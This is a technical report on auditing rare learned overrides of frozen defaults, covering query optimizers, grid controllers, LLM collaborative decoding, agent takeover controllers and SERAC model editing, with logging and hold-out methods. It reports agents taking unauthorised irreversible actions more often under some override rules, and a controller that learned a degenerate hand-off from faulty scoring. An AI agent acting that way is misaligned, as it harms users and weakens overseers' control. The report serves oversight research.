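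Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Learned Query Optimizer in Alibaba MaxCompute* that the cost of an identical query can vary by up to 50% on Alibaba's data warehouse. They consider extra trial runs too expensive and experiments on live queries too risky. Their system, LOAM, instead learns from logs of past queries and predicts each plan's cost under average conditions. It saved up to 30% of processing cost on production workloads, but it can make some projects slower, so a separate selector chooses which projects use it. Weng and colleagues estimate that about 4% of more than 100,000 projects would save at least 10%. LOAM limits overrides mainly by choosing projects, whereas QO-Advisor approves each template separately.

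Lee, Sim and colleagues (2026) argue in *RELOAD* that totals can hide serious slowdowns in individual queries. They tested Balsa, a learned optimizer that replaces the default entirely, and it failed to beat PostgreSQL on 15 of 26 test queries. In tests reported in *LQRS* (2025), AutoSteer, which steers the default optimizer instead of replacing it, was slower in total than Spark SQL's default on three of four benchmarks, by 34% on the worst. *LQRS* presents a rival system, so an independent test would be more convincing.

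Another approach is to set a statistical limit on how long a plan will take and check it while the query runs, as in *Conformal Prediction for Verifiable Learned Query Optimization* (2025). The limit holds only with a chosen probability, so at 90% confidence, one plan in ten may exceed it.

Other systems check for slowdowns after a change goes live. Microsoft's SQL Server can return to the last plan that worked well if a query gets slower, according to Tian. *AIM* (2026) describes a similar safeguard for a system that creates database indexes automatically. A separate program tracks the average processing time of each kind of query and marks an automatic index for removal if the index has made queries slower. Zhang and colleagues planned to move toward this approach by accepting more changes without a full trial and using later runs to catch the bad ones.

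Monitoring can catch changes that were good when tested and later became harmful, but users experience the slowdown until the system detects it. Noise delays detection. If a job runs once a day and its running time has a standard deviation of 10%, a 5% slowdown takes about 16 days to stand out clearly from ordinary variation, even when the job's normal running time is known exactly.

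## Do rare overrides work on language models and their agents?

In the earlier cases, people could read the default or work out what it would do. A grid controller that does nothing has no hidden behaviour, and engineers can inspect all 256 rules of SCOPE's optimizer. A language model used as the default is itself a learned network. Freezing it stops it from changing, but nobody can tell from its parameters how it will respond to a new request.

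An override on a frozen model can only localise changes. A log can show which outputs came from the frozen model and which from the override, but people have to establish that the frozen model's own outputs are acceptable by testing it or from long experience with it.

A frozen model may not behave the same way every time it runs. *Agents' Last Doubt* used a sampling temperature of zero, which should make a model choose the most probable next word every time, but two runs of the same unmodified agent still differed by 0.0068 in benchmark score. When the trial overrides were repeated, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points. An auditor therefore can't be sure that replaying an episode will show what the default would have done.

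### Calling a larger model for a few sentences

Small language models are cheap to run but make many mistakes on multi-step problems. *Trajectory-Triggered Sparse Collaborative Decoding* (Trivedi, Surineni and colleagues, 2026) has a small model write most of a solution and a larger model write short segments of it. Each segment is added to the visible text, and the small model continues from there. The method doesn't change the internals of either model, so it works with commercial models that return only text.

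The trigger has to predict, partway through a solution, whether the small model's final answer will be wrong. Trivedi and colleagues measure these predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong solution receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. They tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The model's uncertainty about the next token (a word or part of one) had an AUC between 0.47 and 0.53, so as a trigger it was about as good as guessing. A model can be confident in a wrong approach, or unsure at one step and still reach the right answer.

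The pattern of uncertainty over the whole solution was far more informative. The predictor tracks 12 measurements, such as the gap between the two most probable tokens, and summarises each in seven ways, including its slope and variability. These summaries and the solution's length give 85 inputs to a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. The 400 training examples record whether the small model's own answer was right, but not whether a call to the larger model helped.

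This predictor's AUC was 0.60 after 16 tokens, 0.82 after 128 and 0.86 on complete solutions, when it is too late to call for help. In a separate test, later changes to the text had less effect on the rest of the solution. The early predictions are therefore weak evidence for calling for help, but waiting for better ones may mean that help comes too late to change the outcome.

By default, the trigger fires when the predicted risk of failure reaches 0.5. It can't fire during a warm-up of 16 tokens, during a cooldown of 8 tokens after each call, or after three calls on the same problem. Software can enforce the number and length of the segments, but length is a poor measure of how much control they have over the text, because a segment of 96 tokens may contain the whole answer.

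The table compares the learned trigger with the best fixed schedule, which calls the larger model once per problem, always at the same point. MATH-500 is a harder set of maths problems. The numbers in brackets show how many tokens the larger model writes per problem, on average.

| Problems | Small model | Larger model | Small model alone | Best fixed schedule | Learned trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
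| GSM8K | Qwen 1.5B | GPT-4o mini | 74.5% | 86.5% (104) | 91.8% (141) |
| GSM8K | Llama 1B | GPT-4o mini | 47.8% | 75.0% (91) | 88.8% (195) |
| GSM8K | Qwen 0.5B | GPT-4o mini | 48.0% | 69.5% (118) | 89.5% (224) |
| GSM8K | Qwen 0.5B | GPT-4o | 48.0% | 72.5% (116) | 91.0% (196) |
| GSM8K | Llama 1B | GPT-4o | 45.0% | 68.5% (66) | 86.5% (192) |
| MATH-500 | Llama 1B | GPT-4o mini | 14.0% | 19.5% (118) | 30.5% (620) |
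| MATH-500 | Llama 1B | GPT-4o | 14.0% | 21.5% (115) | 35.0% (562) |
| MATH-500 | Qwen 0.5B | GPT-4o | 24.5% | 34.5% (129) | 41.5% (536) |
| MATH-500 | Qwen 0.5B | GPT-4o mini | 24.5% | 37.5% (130) | 32.0% (612) |
| MATH-500 | Qwen 1.5B | GPT-4o mini | 42.5% | 46.5% (129) | 42.0% (525) |

The learned trigger did better on all five GSM8K pairs but worse on two of the five MATH-500 pairs. It used more of the larger model's tokens on every pair, 1.4 to 2.9 times as many on GSM8K and 4 to 5 times as many on MATH-500. Three segments of 128 tokens, the longest in the published GSM8K tests, total only 384 tokens, so the MATH-500 runs must have used looser limits.

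The learned trigger still does better in fairer comparisons, where both methods use about the same number of tokens. With Qwen 1.5B on GSM8K, it scored 91.0% using 122 tokens, while fixed insertions of 128 tokens scored 86.5% at the best position. Some of that gain may come from making two short calls instead of one long one. With two small models, the learned trigger beat a fixed schedule with equal token use in 29 of 42 settings.

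The calls were not rare. With Qwen 1.5B and 96-token segments, they averaged 2.18 per problem. If the cap of three applied, at least 73% of problems received a call. The small model alone fails on only about 26%, so at least 47% of problems would have received a call even though the small model solves them alone.

Those needless calls did little harm. The override turned 18.2% of problems from wrong to right and only 1.0% from right to wrong. This explains why lower thresholds worked better here, while higher ones worked better on the 14-substation grid. With Llama 1B, accuracy was 77.2% at a threshold of 0.7, 86.0% at 0.5, and 90.0% when the threshold rose from 0.3 to 0.5.

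The value of this arrangement depends on the price of the larger model. On GSM8K, GPT-4o mini alone scored 93.8% with 275 tokens in 6.8 seconds. When it served as an override on Llama 1B, it generated 195 tokens, and the combination scored 88.8% in 7.8 seconds. The combination used 29% fewer tokens from the larger model, but it was 5 points less accurate and took longer, partly because each call went over a network.

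A simpler design, called a *cascade*, did almost as well. It lets the small model finish, applies the same predictor and has the larger model solve the suspect problems in full. It scored 87.8% with 185 tokens, and the one-point difference is only a handful of problems in a single run. A cascade is also easier to audit, because each answer comes entirely from one model. When the larger model inserts segments into a solution, everything the small model writes afterward depends on them.

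*Speculative decoding* works even better, but it requires access to the larger model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. The larger model checks every token that the small one proposes, so the output follows the larger model's probabilities. With two open Qwen models, speculative decoding scored 93–95% on GSM8K using 244 of the larger model's tokens, while the best version of the learned trigger scored 92% using 330.

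The same test casts doubt on the MATH-500 results, where speculative decoding scored at least 70.5% and the larger model alone scored 48%. These scores should be about equal, so the set-ups must have differed, perhaps in the length limit or in how the software extracted answers.

### A stronger model can be a worse override

Trivedi and colleagues also swapped the larger model while keeping the small model and the trigger the same. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 alone was slightly more accurate than GPT-4o (96.5% against 95.0%), but the small model scored only 79.5% with GPT-4.1 as the override, against 91.0% with GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 wrote 346 tokens per call, compared with 123 for GPT-4o, and its longer segments often replaced a solution that was going well. Its overrides turned 7.0% of problems from right to wrong, against 2.0% for GPT-4o.

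On MATH-500, calls to GPT-4.1 mini reduced accuracy from 42.5% to 37.5%, although that model alone scored 72.0%. A designer therefore has to test an override inside the composite policy, because its standalone score is weak evidence of how well the default will continue from its output.

Trivedi and colleagues propose two conditions for using the method. The predictor's AUC after 128 tokens should be at least 0.70, and the larger model's segments should average no more than 1.2 times the length of its complete solutions. The first condition excludes both losing pairs in the table, but it predicts poorly which pairs will benefit. It also excludes five of the eight winning pairs, including the one with the largest gain, where the AUC was 0.69.

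### Taking over from an agent that uses tools

A language-model agent can search records, send messages or change settings over many turns, so a wrong decision may be impossible to undo. For each turn, the controller in *Agents' Last Doubt* picks only the kind of action: ask the user, look something up, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. The frozen agent then chooses the particular question or tool.

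For each permitted kind of interaction, a small language model predicts the chance of success, the cost and the risk of a *critical error*, which is an irreversible action taken without the required authorisation. The controller picks the kind with the highest predicted success after subtracting cost and risk.

The controller takes over at the first turn, without a learned trigger to decide when it should act. It keeps control until three identical proposals in a row, the stopping rule described earlier, return the episode to the agent. Every override therefore happens near the start, and the controller does not act in an emergency that arises later.

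Without the stopping rule, the controller overrode 92.7% of decisions in simulated tasks and lowered the score by 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the rule, it overrode 22.6% and raised the score by 0.034. That rate is still not rare. The experimenters also varied the number of identical proposals needed to end the controller's turn, and fewer overrides did at least as well, both on the task families used in development and on 89 new families.

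| Identical proposals | Decisions overridden, development tasks | Change in score | Decisions overridden, new tasks | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.9% | +0.0376 | 9.6% | +0.0355 |
| 3 | 19.2% | +0.0358 | 20.1% | +0.0225 |
| 4 | 30.8% | +0.0353 | 31.6% | +0.0044 |
| 5 | 43.9% | +0.0119 | 41.8% | −0.0072 |

To test whether the learned choices mattered, the experimenters compared the learned controller with a fixed schedule that overrode 23.1% of decisions, always with the same kind of action. In the same test, the schedule raised the score by 0.0082 and the learned controller raised it by 0.0279, a difference of 0.0197 (95% interval −0.0043 to 0.0437). A repeat gave a difference of 0.0136 (interval −0.0143 to 0.0415). Both estimates favour the learned controller, but both intervals include zero, so it may be no better than the schedule.

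On new tasks, the controller was no better than chance at identifying the best kind of action, yet the overall score still rose with agents of three sizes, so well-judged choices probably didn't produce the gain. The benefit of the whole system is also uncertain, because the interval for the development tasks includes zero (−0.0189 to 0.0804) once it allows for differences between task families.

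The rate of critical errors also rose in every evaluation that reported it, by 0.022 on the development tasks, 0.0037 on the new ones and 0.0115 with the smallest agent. The benchmark scores any episode with a critical error as zero, but the average score still rose because the agent completed more of its other goals. All the override rules that lowered the score led to fewer critical errors than the agent made alone. An overseer who wanted to prevent irreversible mistakes would therefore choose the wrong rule by looking at the score. A hand-written block on unauthorised actions would address those mistakes directly, as a simulation check does when it rejects a dangerous grid action.

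A better controller could gain several times what the learned one achieved with a single override per episode, if it could identify the right override in advance. The experimenters forced each of the four kinds of action at the first decision only, then let the agent finish alone. The best of these four runs, chosen afterward, beat the best of four ordinary runs by 0.15 on average.

Labels from trial overrides can also train a controller to make bad choices. In a second environment, the experimenters stopped each trial after a fixed number of turns to save computing time, but the scoring program gave zero to any unfinished episode. Handing the task to a person ended the episode at once, so it was the only action that could score above zero. The trained controllers chose it at all 6,771 test decisions. A less extreme scoring fault might have biased them less obviously.

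### Event triggers and a timer

*SPIKE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses hand-written triggers for an agent that plays video games from what appears on the screen. Normally, a large language model receives a short prompt and picks one action at a time, following the latest plan. When a trigger fires, the same model goes through a longer process to review progress and write a new plan. Between plans, it can make local corrections, such as walking around an obstacle, but it can't change the current goal.

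Any of five conditions starts a new plan:

- four steps have passed since the last one
- the screen has changed sharply
- the agent has made no progress for four steps
- it has repeated the same action five times, with no progress for at least two steps
- an action has failed badly, for example because the game doesn't allow it

On 100 tasks in the farming game *Stardew Valley*, the agent completed 18.0%, compared with 13.0% for the best rival system. When the timer was removed from the first condition, the agent completed 11.6%. The 11.6% comes from one run, while the 18.0% is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 1.7 points.

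A version with no event trigger, which spread planning across routine steps, completed 15.7%, so the four event conditions alone seem to have done worse than planning without them. They probably missed cases where a plan had become outdated without a sharp change on the screen or an obvious failure. A timer can catch problems that the designer didn't anticipate. If overrides must stay rare, the timer could trigger a check, and the override could act only if the check finds a problem.

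SPIKE planned often. Its planner made an average of 2.27 model calls per game step, or 2.02 without the timer. A full planning cycle has four stages, so if each stage takes one call, the agent wrote a new plan on more than half of all steps. The experiment is better evidence about dividing work between quick and careful reasoning than about occasional overrides.

### Changing a frozen model for selected inputs

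Sometimes the default model is wrong about one subject, such as the name of a new prime minister, and should otherwise stay as it is. Retraining can correct that answer but may also change others, because the same parameters produce them all. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduces SERAC, a method that leaves the original model unchanged and stores each correction as text in a separate memory.

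For each new input $x$, a *scope classifier* estimates the probability that each stored correction applies. Let $z^*$ be the correction with the highest probability and $\beta$ that probability. A second, usually smaller model $h$ answers if $\beta$ is at least 0.5:

$$\tilde f(x) = \begin{cases} f_{\text{base}}(x) & \text{if } \beta < 0.5 \\ h(z^*, x) & \text{if } \beta \ge 0.5 \end{cases}$$

This is the composite policy from the beginning of the report, with the scope classifier as the trigger. Given the correction "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson", the classifier should fire on a rephrasing of the question and on "True or false: Theresa May is the UK PM", but not on unrelated questions.

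Mitchell and colleagues measure spill-over by *drawdown*, the share of out-of-scope inputs on which the edited system's answer differs from the original model's. In SERAC, only a false trigger can cause drawdown, because every other out-of-scope input goes to the unchanged model. Methods that edit the parameters can change the answer to any input. In a hard question-answering test with ten corrections, SERAC answered 91.3% of in-scope questions correctly and had a drawdown of 2.8%. MEND and ENN, which edit parameters, each answered about half of the in-scope questions correctly and had drawdowns of 25.5% and 45.3%.

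Drawdown depends heavily on which unrelated inputs the testers choose. If a correction concerns the type of the ship USS Lawrence, a question about a mountain is an easy test of the trigger, and a question about the type of USS Sumner is a hard one. The table shows how often the classifier was right for each kind of input. The fact-checking data don't separate direct from indirect in-scope cases.

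| Input | Question answering | Fact-checking |
|---|---|---|
| In scope, rephrased | 98.5% | 90.9% (all in-scope inputs) |
| In scope, needs inference | 85.5% | – |
| Out of scope, unrelated | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Out of scope, near miss | 96.7% | 70.6% |

In fact-checking, the trigger fired wrongly on 29.4% of near misses (inputs close to a correction), but the overall drawdown was only 5.1%. The drawdown is lower because it also covers easy inputs, and because a false trigger doesn't always change the answer. A reader who saw only the drawdown would badly underestimate how often the trigger fires wrongly on near misses.

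Missed triggers can instead make a system contradict itself. The classifier failed to fire on 14.5% of the questions that needed some inference. A system might therefore name the new prime minister when asked directly, then confirm that the previous one is still in office, whereas the original model would have given outdated answers to both questions.

False triggers also do more harm here than in the maths experiments. SERAC's second model answered only 12.3% of unrelated questions and 4.2% of near misses correctly, because it had learned to answer from a relevant correction. A needless switch to this model therefore usually gives a wrong answer, whereas a needless call to a larger model usually left a correct answer correct. False triggers also make up a larger share of switches when corrections are rarely relevant. If one question in 1,000 concerned a correction, a false-positive rate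 of 0.4% would make about four in five switches needless.

Spill-over also depends on the type of classifier. One type converts the input and the correction into separate lists of numbers and measures the distance between them. The other reads both texts together, which takes more compute. In a fact-checking comparison, drawdown was 24.7% with the first type and 7.4% with the second. Many of the claims differ only in a number, such as 105,000 deaths against 111,000, and converting the texts separately can easily lose that difference.

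An even simpler trigger stores the original model's internal state for the corrected question, along with the new answer. If a later input produces a state within a set distance of the stored one, the system returns that answer. A designer can read and adjust the distance, but the override can only repeat one answer. It answered 94.4% of rephrased questions correctly, with a drawdown of 5.1%, but only 51.5% of the harder questions, because questions such as "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" need a different answer from the stored one.

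Mitchell and colleagues also tested SERAC's trigger with a weaker override, which added the relevant correction to the prompt and let the original model answer. On the harder questions, only 27.8% of its in-scope answers were correct, so a good trigger achieved little when the model ignored the correction. The largest model in these main tests had 770 million parameters, and current models follow their prompts much better, so this weakness may have shrunk. The tests also used short questions and claims, which are easier to match to a correction than a long conversation on many subjects.

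SERAC has advantages for an auditor. It stores each correction as a separate piece of text, and the order in which people add them makes no difference. Deleting a correction removes its effect, because the original model never changed. SERAC's performance barely fell with 75 corrections in memory, while MEND and ENN almost completely failed.

However, the memory can grow without limit. Mitchell and colleagues suggest clearing it periodically by training a copy of the original model to imitate the whole system. That would save space, but it would merge the default and its overrides into one network's parameters, where an auditor could no longer list the corrections, delete one or see when it applied.

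## What must an auditor be able to inspect and test?

A rare override gives reviewers few decisions to read, but whether that makes it easy to audit depends mainly on the trigger. Suppose a system keeps its overrides in a table of 500 exceptions, each with a condition and an action. At five minutes per entry, a reviewer can read the whole table in about 42 hours. The reviewer then knows everything the override can do until someone edits the table, as engineers do with QO-Advisor's file of approved rule changes.

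Suppose the trigger is a neural network that fires in 0.1% of cases, so ten million cases produce 10,000 firings. An auditor who reviewed them all would know where the trigger had fired but couldn't predict what it would do in an unfamiliar case.

The other 9,990,000 cases matter too, because the override may have failed to act in some of them when it should have. If it failed in one of every 10,000, there are 999 misses, and a random sample of 1,000 of these cases has only about a 10% chance of containing one or more. A low intervention rate gives the auditor fewer interventions to read, but it doesn't make the trigger easier to understand.

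### Four objects of inspection

A composite policy has four parts, and an auditor needs something different from each:

- **The default.** The auditor needs its exact version and a record of how well it performs alone.
- **The trigger.** The auditor needs its error rates in both directions, which means examining silences as well as firings.
- **The override.** The auditor needs the full list of actions it can take and the limits that separate software enforces on them.
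- **The combining rule.** This settles which component has priority, how long the override keeps control, and what happens when a check rejects its action or its allowance runs out.

An auditor can easily overlook the combining rule because it may be only a few lines of code. Liu combined the rules from each task's eight networks into one policy. One task was Acrobot, in which a two-part arm must swing its tip up to a set height and the worst possible score is −500. The networks' rules usually disagreed, so the combined policy needed a way to choose between them. With the same set of rules each time, choosing the rule with the highest confidence scored −443, choosing at random scored −187, and choosing the rule with the highest average reward scored −500.

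Testing the parts separately can miss a bad combination, as with the small language models that called larger ones. In Liu's pole-balancing task, one network scored 486 out of 500 alone but 96 when a fixed set of rules, extracted during its own training, overrode it. Across all eight networks, however, the rules raised the average score from 225 to 272. The overrides were frequent, with the rules acting on 61–95% of steps.

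### Passing one test doesn't mean passing another

Liu divides auditability into six tests and argues that nobody should average them into one score.

| Test | What the auditor checks | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trace integrity | The record matches what ran | Why the system acted |
| Lossless coding | The compressed log restores the original exactly | What the policy does |
| Rule coverage | The extracted rules apply to new cases | Whether the rules are right |
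| Behavioural agreement | Two policies act alike in new states | Whether they share the same logic |
| Composition quality | The combined policy performs well, with a known mix of decisions | Whether a better combining rule exists |
| Value-model reliability | The value estimates hold on new data | Whether a policy built on them is sound |

The logs passed the first two tests on both tasks, but agreement in the behavioural test was near chance, as described earlier. The rules of the two pole-balancing networks that produced this result agreed on all 77 shared conditions. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the rules sorted each measurement into only four ranges, so a single rule covered many different states.

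Comparing agreement with chance matters even more when overrides are rarely needed, because a trigger that never fires would then agree with a perfect trigger in almost every case. Agreement is therefore informative only if the auditor measures it separately for cases that need an override and cases that don't.

If a trigger compares estimated values, an auditor must be able to test whether the value model is reliable. On Acrobot, Liu's estimates hardly varied between states, and the policy built on them chose the same action in all 50,000 test states. A trigger using estimates like these could log every comparison accurately even though the comparisons were meaningless.

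### Replacing a network with readable rules

If a network is too hard to read, a designer can train a simpler model to copy it. In June 2026, Dmitruka and Freivalds reported the drawbacks of doing this with a 100-leaf decision tree. The original network controlled a simulated grid with 14 substations and chose among 219 actions. They trained the tree on the network's choices in states where at least one line was above 85% of its capacity.

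The tree matched the network's first choice in only 78.3% of test states, but its choice was among the network's top three in 99.9%. Performance improved on 100 new episodes of up to three weeks.

| Controller | Mean reward | Mean steps survived (of 6,048) | Episodes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,821 | 1,584 | 3 |
| Network | 4,530 | 3,884 | 37 |
| Decision tree | 5,584 | 4,728 | 59 |

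Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network had not finished learning and still chose partly at random, while the tree always takes the same action in the same state. A better-trained network might have been harder to beat. Their forest of 100 trees, with 190,628 nodes in total, performed no better than the single tree.

The tree is useful to an auditor only if it is deployed in place of the network. It chooses a different action from the network in about a fifth of the test states, and it relies mainly on how the substations are wired, while the network relies mainly on line loading. An auditor who read the tree to understand a network still in control would often be wrong about both what the network does and why.

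The tree is also simpler than its 100 leaves suggest, because one branch near the top covers 89.6% of the samples and points to a single switching action. A rule that always recommended that action might also match the network fairly often. When overrides are rare, the few unusual cases are the difficult ones to copy, but they barely affect an overall agreement score.

### Readable rules can still be wrong

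In *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, Sarghaleh and Hazrati (October 2026) tested rules that anyone can read. In their study, a learned policy decides who may open a document or complete a task, and fixed denials overrule it. This is the reverse of a rare learned override on a fixed default, so the study gives no evidence about learned overrides. It does apply to hand-written triggers and tables of exceptions, which have the same kind of conditions.

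The study used five public access policies, each with a plain-language description and a set of formal rules. One author wrote denials from the descriptions, and a program compared each denial with every request the formal rules allow.

In one policy, a description allows only members of the sales department to send, view or search invoices, but another rule lets auditors read them. A denial copied from the description would therefore block the auditors. Of the 23 denials based on such explicit restrictions, 16 blocked at least one legitimate request. Three language models wrote their own denials without seeing the formal rules, and 63 of those 109 denials also blocked legitimate requests. In 97% of the wrongly blocked cases, a different rule in the policy granted the permission.

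Only two of the policies, one for documents and one for field workers, contained explicit restrictions. The author's unchecked denials would have withheld 52% of what the first policy grants and 55% of what the second does. With the learned policy's own mistakes, the totals were 54% and 58%. When Sarghaleh and Hazrati kept only the denials that had passed the check, the totals fell to 6% and 3%, the same as for the learned policy alone.

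An auditor who counted only improper grants would have preferred the unchecked set, which cut the share of improper requests granted on the document policy from 30% to 8%, while the checked set cut it only to 28%. Reviewers can misjudge an override in the same way if they count the failures it prevents but not the ordinary cases it disrupts.

The check covered all 600,000 possible requests under the document policy. If a denial wrongly blocked 400 of them, a spot check of 1,000 random requests would have a 51% chance of missing all 400. Checking all the denials for all five policies took about a tenth of a second.

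Twelve of the language models' 113 denials matched no request. One concerned registered private receivers, but every private receiver in the data was unregistered. A denial like this passes any test for wrongful blocking because it never blocks anything. For a table of 500 exceptions, an auditor should therefore check that each entry applies to at least one case and does not change the cases the default handles well. Checking every case requires a finite list of cases and a known right answer for each, and a power grid with thousands of continuous measurements has neither.

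### What to log

A log should let an auditor rerun any decision and see which part of the system produced it.

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| State as the components received it, including cooldowns and remaining allowance | Rerunning the decision |
| Versions of the default, trigger, override and combining rule | Identifying the system that made it |
| Trigger score and threshold | Finding near misses on either side |
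| Actions proposed by the default and by the override | Checking whether the override changed anything |
| Probability of withholding the override, and the result of the draw | Weighting the case correctly |
| Action taken and the reason | Finding rejected actions and exhausted allowances |
| Outcome and its date | Connecting the decision to later harm |

The system should record the actions proposed by both the default controller and the override, even when the trigger does not fire. Otherwise, auditors cannot study the cases where the override did not act. If running the override on every case takes too much computing power, a designer can run it on a random sample of the cases where the trigger did not fire, sampling more heavily near the threshold, and log each case's probability of being selected.

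An auditor also needs to see the reason for each action. Liu's system labels each decision by whether the rule sources agreed, only one had a rule, they conflicted, or none applied and a fallback acted. In an early version that accepted only rules with at least 90% confidence, the fallback made every decision. With only a score, the fallback's performance would have looked like that of the combined rules.

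Liu also protected the log with a *hash chain*, where each record includes a short code calculated from its contents and the previous record's code. If one record is changed, the codes no longer match from that point on. When Liu altered one value at the start of a 100,000-decision log, the verification program rejected it at the first step. The chain can't prove that the original recorder was honest, and anyone who can recalculate all the codes could hide a change unless someone else holds a copy.

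Some outcomes arrive late. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk about fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, Manapat says that cardholders may take two months to dispute a payment. The team therefore left a 60-day gap between the latest data used for a model and the model's launch.

### What an override hides

Even a perfect log records only what happened after the action the system took. If an override rewires a grid and no blackout follows, the override may have prevented one, or there may have been no danger. Stripe warns merchants about the same problem with blocked payments, saying in its documentation that there is "no way of knowing" which would have proved fraudulent.

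This also makes retraining difficult. In Manapat's account, Stripe trained a new model after a year of blocking suspicious payments, and it performed much worse than the first. The blocked payments had no outcomes to learn from, so the new data lacked most of the clearest fraud.

The remedy is to withhold a small share of the interventions at random. In a hypothetical example from Manapat, a model marks 100,000 of a million payments for blocking but lets 5% of those 100,000 through. Of the 5,000 payments let through, 4,000 prove fraudulent. Each payment let through represents 20 marked payments, so about 80,000 of the marked payments, or 80%, were fraudulent. The unmarked payments include another 10,000 frauds, so the model identifies about 89% of all fraud.

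For a learned override, the trigger fires as usual, but the default occasionally keeps control. Let $q_i$ be the chance of withholding override $i$, let $w_i$ be 1 if the system withheld it and 0 if not, and let $y_i$ be the outcome. Over $n$ firings, the estimated average effect of the override is

$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{(1-w_i)\,y_i}{1-q_i} - \frac{w_i\,y_i}{q_i}\right]$$

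Suppose a grid trigger fires 2,000 times and the system withholds the override in 5% of those firings. An overload follows 30 of the 100 firings where the override was withheld and 190 of the 1,900 where it went ahead. The rates are 30% and 10%, so the override appears to prevent an overload in 20% of firings, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 29%. Withholding the 100 overrides to measure this caused about 20 extra overloads.

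The result of withholding an override depends on how long the default then keeps control. If the trigger can fire again five minutes later, withholding one override measures only the effect of a short delay. To measure the effect of the whole override system, the designer can wait until the trigger first fires in an episode, then randomly choose whether to allow overrides or leave the default in control until the episode ends. The two groups of episodes are comparable because no override has acted in either group before that choice.

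Cases where the trigger didn't fire can't replace cases where the override was withheld, because the trigger's inputs indicated less reason to act. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) similarly argues that patients who received a medical risk score but no treatment can't substitute for patients whose scores were withheld.

Randomly withholding the override when it would have fired measures how much its firings help, but doesn't find cases where it should have fired and didn't. An overload after the override stayed off shows that the default failed, but doesn't show that the override would have done better. An auditor can rerun such cases in a simulator with the override active, or look for warning signs that people noticed but the trigger didn't detect.

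### When withholding is unacceptable

Random withholding has the strengths of a clinical trial, but anyone in the withheld group loses the benefit of the intervention, as *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) notes. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) examines when this is justified in medicine.

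One example is QRISK3, which estimates a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. A high score may lead a doctor to prescribe statins. If the statins work, those patients stay healthier, and a model retrained on their records will underestimate the risk for similar people. Withholding the scores from a random group of patients and their doctors would provide records that the scores hadn't affected. These patients could still receive any treatment, but their doctors would decide without the score.

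Chislett and colleagues argue that such groups are generally necessary for updating these models, since inaccurate scores may eventually harm everyone. They also say that where patients could come to harm without an intervention, withholding scores may be unjustifiable even if the patients consent. How to choose the group raises further problems:

- Choosing patients at random gives the most representative data, but in their proposal nobody asks the individual patients for consent.
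- Choosing whole hospitals lets doctors treat all their own patients alike, but makes the quality of care depend on where a patient lives.
- Asking for volunteers respects individual choice, but volunteers differ from other patients and there may be too few of them.

The same reasoning rules out randomly withholding a collision warning from pilots. Withholding a change to a database job is much easier to defend, because the usual result is a slower job. For systems between these extremes, a designer can withhold the override only where the default's mistakes are reversible, and let the override take over if conditions become dangerous. The analysis must then count the cases where it took over in the withheld group, or the default will look safer than it is.

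According to the 2022 hold-out study, the group must also be large enough to give an accurate model but no larger than necessary, because its members are denied the benefit. Manapat's approach lets more payments through near the blocking threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few at the highest scores. A company could also set a monthly limit on the fraud it will accept for this purpose. If some overrides have no chance of being withheld, the method gives no estimate for them, so auditors may learn least about the overrides that look most clearly justified.

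Matching is a possible substitute. *Virtual Control Group* (2022) pairs cases that received an intervention with similar cases that didn't, and uses the outcomes of the second group to estimate what would have happened without the intervention. Similar cases are hard to find when an override acts at a fixed threshold. If it always acts above 90% loading, the closest untouched cases are all below 90%. They are probably less dangerous, so the comparison will tend to understate what the override prevents.

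### How many harmless overrides are enough?

Suppose an override has acted $n$ times without causing harm. If the true chance of harm is $p$ each time and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is called the *rule of three* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Drug regulators require it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30.

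Showing that an override causes harm less than 1% of the time takes about 300 overrides with no harm. If the trigger fires once in 10,000 decisions, collecting that many overrides takes about 3 million decisions. A grid controller that decides every five minutes would need more than 28 years. A database that plans hundreds of thousands of jobs a day would need a few weeks at most.

One harmful case raises the requirement to about 475 overrides. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a version of the formula for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, a record with no harmful cases needs about 460 overrides. The limit applies only to the group tested. If 30 of 300 harmless overrides happened at night, the limit for night-time overrides is still about 10%.

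The number of overrides can overstate the evidence when they happen in clusters. If 300 overrides happened during 30 storms, they may be closer to 30 independent tests, which again gives a limit of about 10%.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* suggests asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. An auditor should likewise ask whether harm caused by an override would have shown up in the log if it appeared weeks later or in another part of the system. A clean record also doesn't prove that the override is useful. If the override is withheld in 5% of 300 firings, the default acts in only about 15 of them. Even if it caused no harm in those cases, its harm rate could be as high as 18%.

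Engineers can produce more override firings in simulation, as aviation does with encounter models. The resulting limit applies to the simulated cases, so it holds in operation only if the simulation represents real conditions well.

### When old evidence stops applying

Predictions about an override become less reliable when its inputs change. Chislett and colleagues list several kinds of drift: the outcome may become more or less common, the inputs may shift, or the relationship between inputs and outcomes may change. A system's interventions can also alter the data it later learns from.

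How often a rare trigger fires is especially sensitive to shifts in the average reading, because the trigger responds to extreme values. Suppose it fires when a normally distributed reading is at least 3.09 standard deviations above average, which happens in 0.1% of cases. If the average rises by half a standard deviation and the trigger stays the same, it fires in 0.48% of cases, nearly five times as often. If the average falls by the same amount instead, the rate drops to about 0.017%.

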